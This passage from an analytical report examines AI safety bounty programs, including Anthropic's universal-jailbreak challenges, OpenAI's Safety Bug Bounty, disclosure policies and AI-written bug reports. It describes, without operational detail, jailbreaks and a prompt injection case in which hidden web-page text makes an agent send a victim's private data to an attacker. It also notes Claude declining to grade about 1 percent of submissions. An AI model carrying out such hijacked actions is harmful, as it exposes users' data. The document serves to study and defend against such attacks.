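### Anthropic's jailbreak bounties

Anthropic has used bounties to test whether its safeguards keep Claude from helping people make weapons. By the summer of 2024, it had an invitation-only program with HackerOne for safety problems in its public models. That summer, it also offered up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks of a system it had not yet released. Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* defines a universal jailbreak as one that gets a model to answer a set number of specific harmful questions. Much like a Snap flag, this definition turns a general worry about misuse into a result people can count.

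The first test used ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on the test over two months, and none found a universal jailbreak. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run. A chatbot that refuses nearly everything is hard to jailbreak, so the result was weak evidence that a product people would want to use could resist jailbreaks.

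Anthropic then put an improved version online from February 3 to 10, 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. It offered no money until the third day, when it announced $10,000 for the first person to get through all eight questions and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. No one succeeded for five days. Four participants then got through all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid both prizes and gave the other two successful entrants $25,000 between them, for a total of $55,000.

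Anthropic counted 339 participants who passed at least one question and estimated that they spent a total of 3,700 hours on the challenge. The payout averaged about $15 an hour, and almost everyone worked for free. That is cheap for a company but a poor deal for most testers, although some may have taken part for the challenge or the recognition.

In the February challenge, Anthropic checked answers in bulk by having Claude compare each one with an answer from a model without safeguards. An answer counted as harmful if Claude decided it contained enough of the same detail. Claude refused to grade about 1 percent of submissions, and Anthropic estimated that rerunning the grading would have changed 0.26 percent of results. Testers also got instant feedback that a real attacker would not have, and Anthropic acknowledged that this made its system easier to beat.

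In May 2025 Anthropic (2025) opened another invitation-only bounty with HackerOne, offering up to $25,000 for each verified universal jailbreak of an updated system. It later moved the participants to a new program for Claude Opus 4, but its announcement includes no results from either program. In 2026 Anthropic reported that testers had not yet found a universal jailbreak for the next generation of the safeguards.

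### Bounties in NIST's guidance

Cohen wants official guidance to recommend programs like these. In her 2024 filing, she asked NIST for a technical guide to different kinds of AI testing, including bias bounties. Her latest request to the agency concerns its Cyber AI Profile, a voluntary guide to managing the cybersecurity risks of AI. HackerOne had recommended bug bounties in March 2025, but the preliminary draft NIST published that December did not mention them, though it covered AI red teaming and vulnerability disclosure.

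In January 2026, Cohen tried again in HackerOne's *Comments on NIST Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*. She argued that bounties are especially good at finding problems such as prompt injection, data leakage and unexpected model behavior, but offered no data comparing them with other tests. She proposed adding bounties to ID.RA-08, the entry on how an organization receives, analyzes and responds to vulnerability disclosures.

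That entry gave her little to build on. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) assigned it the lowest of three priority levels for organizations securing their own AI systems, with only the note that "standard cybersecurity practices apply". The paper gave disclosure top priority for defending against AI-enabled attacks, because such attacks can exploit flaws quickly and at scale. That is a reason to fix software faster, but it doesn't require a new kind of bounty.

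NIST received more than 1,400 comments on the draft. Its *Discussion Essay* (2026), written for a public session in April, proposed dropping the priority levels and replacing the phrase about standard practices with "No AI-specific cybersecurity program considerations were identified". If NIST uses only the new phrase for ID.RA-08, the entry will contradict Cohen more directly than the draft did, because she argues that disclosure programs need changes for AI.

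She has no final answer yet. In May a NIST manager expected the profile to appear "sometime this summer", according to Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026). In November the project page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, still gave the status as "Reviewing Comments" and listed no new draft. (NIST has replaced "AI" with "SI", for "super intelligence", in the project's name.) The profile will be voluntary, but a mention in it could still help a security manager get money to run a bounty, since NIST noted in its essay that organizations may use the profile to justify requests for resources.

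### Shared flaw reports

A bounty report normally goes to one company and covers one flaw, but many products can share the same model or weakness. In *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, Cohen and Sherrets propose a broader system based on a paper they wrote with researchers in machine learning, security, law and policy. Testers would report AI flaws on a standard form, and companies would publish clear rules for handling the reports and offer a safe harbor. A central disclosure hub would collect and analyze flaws and share them across organizations. Cohen and Sherrets also support bounties for AI flaws and cite HackerOne's work with Anthropic as an example.

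The hub would address the problem Cohen raised at the copyright hearing by giving testers somewhere to report flaws in another company's model. Other companies that rent the model could also learn of the flaws. Testers would still need the model's owner to grant them a safe harbor.

Cohen and Sherrets do not say who would run the hub or decide when to share a report. The timing is difficult because a jailbreak that works on several models may keep working on some of them long after one developer has blocked it. Sharing the report early would help the other developers, but attackers could use the jailbreak if the report leaked from the hub.

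The proposal also conflicts with how HackerOne's customers usually work. Cohen and Sherrets favor a "default to disclosure", but most AI red teaming is private. A hub would need full reports, including some that companies paid to receive in confidence.

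## The limits of crowdsourced testing

Cohen has acknowledged that programs like HackerOne's reach only part of the AI industry. In March 2024 she filed a comment supporting the copyright exemption that the Copyright Office later refused. Researchers can test some models without an exemption by joining a company's bounty or research-access program, but Cohen wrote that such programs are limited in availability and scope. Many companies have no program, and those that have one choose what outsiders may test and often admit only selected people. A developer's program also does not cover copies of its model that other firms have deployed.

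Cohen concluded that these programs complement legal protection for independent research but cannot replace it. Suppose a researcher wants to compare how six companies' chatbots answer questions about immigration. Two of the companies have no program, two accept only security reports, and one admits only testers it has invited. The researcher would have permission to test only one of the six chatbots, while a legal exemption would cover them all.

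Cohen's concession deserves some weight because it limits what HackerOne can claim about its own product. She also warned in 2024 that companies must not let red teaming replace other safeguards.

### What AI companies agree to hear about

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), researchers at the University of Edinburgh, have since measured how limited the programs are. For *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, they took 264 companies from the research firm Gartner's lists of AI products. They looked for a disclosure policy on each company's website, on the main bounty platforms and in security.txt, a standard file that tells visitors where to report flaws. They followed the policies up to August 2025.

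The study found no reporting channel at 96 of the 264 companies, or 36 percent. Another 40 percent ran bounties, 16 percent ran programs without pay, and the rest gave only a contact address. Just 48 companies mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Of those policies, 67 percent had a section on safe harbor, compared with 18 percent of the policies that did not mention AI. By these figures, only about a fifth of all the companies offered testers any safe harbor.

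The companies that did mention AI flaws were much readier to accept those that resemble ordinary security holes.

| Type of AI flaw | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Actions without authorization | 8 | 0 |
| Copying the model (extraction) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
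| Hallucination (false statements) | 1 | 6 |

Eight companies excluded flaws for lack of demonstrable impact, seven because the model was behaving as expected, and five because testers could not reliably reproduce the problems. Google argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. The argument about the user's own session works for rude language but not for weapons instructions, where the likely victims are outside the session.

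Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 260 academic papers and 320 incidents from a public database of AI failures. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41 percent of the incidents, but only 5 percent of the companies accepted reports of them. Academic security researchers had much the same priorities as the companies, and more than half of their papers dealt with attacks on the models themselves, such as poisoning the training data or copying the model.

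The gap between 41 and 5 percent is probably somewhat exaggerated. The incident database depends on news reports and public submissions, so it captures visible failures more often than leaks that a company fixes quietly. A company may also accept reports of flaws that its policy does not mention. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, patched a prompt injection flaw although its policy did not cover AI. The researchers also could not see inside private programs, where much AI red teaming takes place. But outsiders without an invitation have only the public policy to go by, and for them the study supports Cohen's description.

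The paper by Piao and colleagues gives less support to Cohen's wish for bounties on bias and other harmful output. They did not recommend that companies put such problems in scope. They suggested that companies set up separate channels for safety reports, monitor trends and share data with outside researchers. They also urged businesses that build on someone else's model to forward relevant reports to its maker, which would help with the problem Cohen described at the copyright hearing.

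### OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty

OpenAI was among the companies in the Edinburgh study that sent reports about model behavior to a separate channel that offered no rewards. It argued that such problems were "not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". But in March 2026 it announced its public Safety Bug Bounty, which makes the program a useful test of how far a developer can extend the approach Cohen recommends.

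Much of the program concerns agents, AI systems that act on a user's behalf. OpenAI accepts reports of prompt injection that hijacks a victim's agent, for example when hidden text on a web page makes the agent send the victim's private information to an attacker. It also accepts reports of other harmful actions by agents, leaks of its proprietary information, and ways around its account controls. OpenAI decides whether to pay for a report and how much. Researchers can earn up to $7,500 for a severe, consistently reproducible problem if they also recommend a remedy, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

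Jailbreaks that produce rude language or easily searchable information earn nothing. OpenAI may reward flaws outside its list if they create a direct path to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". By requiring such steps, OpenAI has kept most of its original objection. It now pays for safety problems if its engineers can fix them in roughly the way they fix security bugs.

OpenAI also requires a prompt injection attack to work at least 50 percent of the time. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, called this far too high, since an attack can do serious damage even if it rarely works. That is a good objection, especially for attacks that are very easy to repeat. If 1,000 people's agents read a malicious page and the attack works on one in ten, the attacker hijacks about 100 of them. OpenAI's staff could easily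 confirm such a flaw, because the attack would almost certainly work at least once in 50 attempts. The program's detailed rules, as the critic quotes them, are looser than the announcement and allow less reliable attacks with a high impact if the researcher can prove the result was not a fluke.

The same critic found that the program had rewarded only six flaws and the average payout over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. OpenAI's older security bounty had rewarded 409 flaws since April 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. The security program has had more time and covers more familiar kinds of flaws, so its total should be higher. The critic thought the most likely reason for the low total was that OpenAI's systems were already fairly robust, but also suggested that few people might know about the program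 or that OpenAI might be interpreting its rules narrowly to save money. Outsiders can't tell which is right because OpenAI does not say which reports it has accepted or rejected.

The private program for biological risks pays far more. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) made it permanent and doubled the top reward to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak that defeats a set biosafety challenge. Researchers must sign a nondisclosure agreement to take part. OpenAI has good reason to keep secret a jailbreak that could help someone make a biological weapon. But if the agreement also stops testers from discussing how OpenAI handled their reports, other researchers cannot judge whether the program treats people fairly before spending weeks on it.

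### Which AI flaws suit a bounty

OpenAI's conditions favor flaws that one person can demonstrate and one team can fix. Suppose a tester finds that a bank's assistant will show a customer someone else's balance if the customer types in that person's account number. The bank adds a check on who owns the account, and an engineer repeats the tester's steps to see whether the fix worked. An ordinary bounty handles this well, even though the product uses AI.

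Showing bias takes much more evidence. A hiring model might recommend 50 percent of qualified men and 45 percent of equally qualified women. By a standard statistical calculation, a tester would need about 1,560 applications from each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. Many testers would hit a rate limit before submitting that many. If a tester did report a difference, the company would have to check the tester's method, because a careless choice of applications could produce a difference even if the model were unbiased.

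Bias is also harder to fix. The company might have to retrain the model on different data, then repeat the whole test to check that the new version has not become unfair to someone else. Twitter's bias contest avoided some of these difficulties by giving entrants the code and having judges assess their methods. A company that wants to find bias in a commercial model would probably do better to run a similar contest, or pay a few researchers for a proper study, than to add bias to the scope of its bug bounty.

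Rare behavior is even harder for outside testers to find. If an assistant gives dangerous medical advice in one conversation out of 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 conversations for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. If the assistant has a million conversations a day, it would give about 100 such answers daily, and the company could search its logs for them. An outside tester doesn't have those logs and might reasonably give up after a few hundred attempts. A bounty can still help if someone finds a prompt that triggers the behavior reliably, because the company can then study it like any other reproducible flaw.

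A company can pay bounties for jailbreaks if it defines success in advance, as Anthropic did, but blocking one successful prompt may do little to stop the next. The company therefore has to use the reports to improve its safeguards over time. Paying for reports on that basis is reasonable, but it is closer to funding research than to paying for a repair.

### The flood of AI-written reports

A bounty also depends on people who have time to read what testers send. AI has made it much easier to write a plausible security report, even about a flaw that does not exist. The best-known bounty harmed by such reports is the one for curl, a free and very widely used tool for transferring data. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, told The Stack that the program had found about 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid more than $100,000, but that low-quality reports were putting the system at risk. Stenberg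 had tried asking reporters to declare their use of AI, banning offenders and shaming them publicly, but these measures did not work well enough, and curl ended the bounty at the end of January 2026.

The project also moved its security reports from HackerOne to GitHub, which Stenberg soon decided was a mistake. curl returned to HackerOne on March 1, but without the rewards (*curl security moves again*, 2026). By April the junk reports had largely disappeared. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg wrote that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate and nearly all involved AI, but most were now very good. About 15 to 16 percent described real vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024.

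Ending curl's bounty payments may partly explain the drop in junk reports, but AI tools were also improving during those months, and maintainers of many other open-source projects told Stenberg that they saw the same trend. Still, curl now gets more and better reports without paying for them, which is awkward for anyone selling bounties. A less famous project might not get the same result. The better reports have not reduced the work, and Stenberg expected the growing volume to make the overload on maintainers worse.

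Other programs have had similar surges. Wordfence's *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026) reports that submissions to a bounty for flaws in WordPress software had risen 453 percent since October 2025. The share of submitters who said they had used AI rose from 16 percent to about 66 percent of reports. In July, GitHub split its own bounty into public and private programs after a flood of AI-generated reports (Hale, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*, 2026). If other companies do the same, more testing will go to selected people, which is one of the limits Cohen described in 2024.

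### HackerOne's figures and its answer

HackerOne maintains that the surge consists largely of real findings. In April 2026 it announced that submissions had grown 76 percent in a year, reaching a record in March, and that the share confirmed as exploitable had held steady at about 25 percent. Its chief executive, Kara Sprague, cited the same growth in McKinsey's *HackerOne CEO Kara Sprague on how AI is reshaping cybersecurity* and denied that the additional reports were just noise.

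Even if the share of exploitable reports stays the same, reviewers have more work when the number of reports grows. For every 100 reports a year earlier, about 25 were exploitable and 75 were not. With 76 percent more reports, about 44 are exploitable and 132 are not, so someone has to read and reject 57 more reports to find 19 more real flaws. HackerOne is more candid about this in *Navigating the AI Wave*, a post that acknowledges duplicates and unverifiable submissions among the new reports.

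Companies are also struggling to fix the flaws they confirm. HackerOne (2026) counted 92,194 valid reports and $89.1 million in payouts from July 2025 to June 2026. The average time to resolve a report fell from 135 days to 62 over two years, but the backlog of valid, unresolved reports grew 131 percent. Valid reports of AI flaws rose 222 percent in the same two years while the number of programs covering AI doubled, so reports per program rose about 60 percent. Reports of misinformation rose 455 percent, so at least some customers accept reports about the content of a model's answers as well as leaked data.

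HackerOne has a lot to gain from these numbers. It sells both testing and tools for sorting the resulting reports and fixing the flaws they describe, and it published its April figures while announcing a product to deal with the surge. Stenberg provides some independent support, since he had taken curl off the platform and had no obvious reason to flatter it, but he confirms only that volume rose and quality recovered for one project. Nobody outside HackerOne has checked the 25 percent figure, and neither source shows that a bounty finds more AI flaws for the money than an internal team or a hired auditor would.

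Sprague argues that human testers are valuable because they understand what a flaw means for a business. In an interview with Zorz (2026), *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO*, she said AI was good at finding familiar bugs at scale but less reliable when a weakness depended on how a company operated, as when customers could abuse a refund process. She argued that people also bring more varied ideas than a set of models trained on similar data. In HackerOne's survey, 72 percent of researchers named flaws in business logic as their fastest-growing category. Sprague would not predict how long the human advantage would last.

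Her argument seems plausible for AI safety testing too, where a tester may need to know which answer would hurt a particular group of people. But the survey covers researchers who already earn money on HackerOne's platform, and it measures where they work, which is only indirect evidence of what AI cannot do. Sprague also expects routine findings to pay less as automated tools take over. Beginners often learn on routine bugs, so companies that stop paying for such bugs may lose some of the newcomers who would bring the variety she values.
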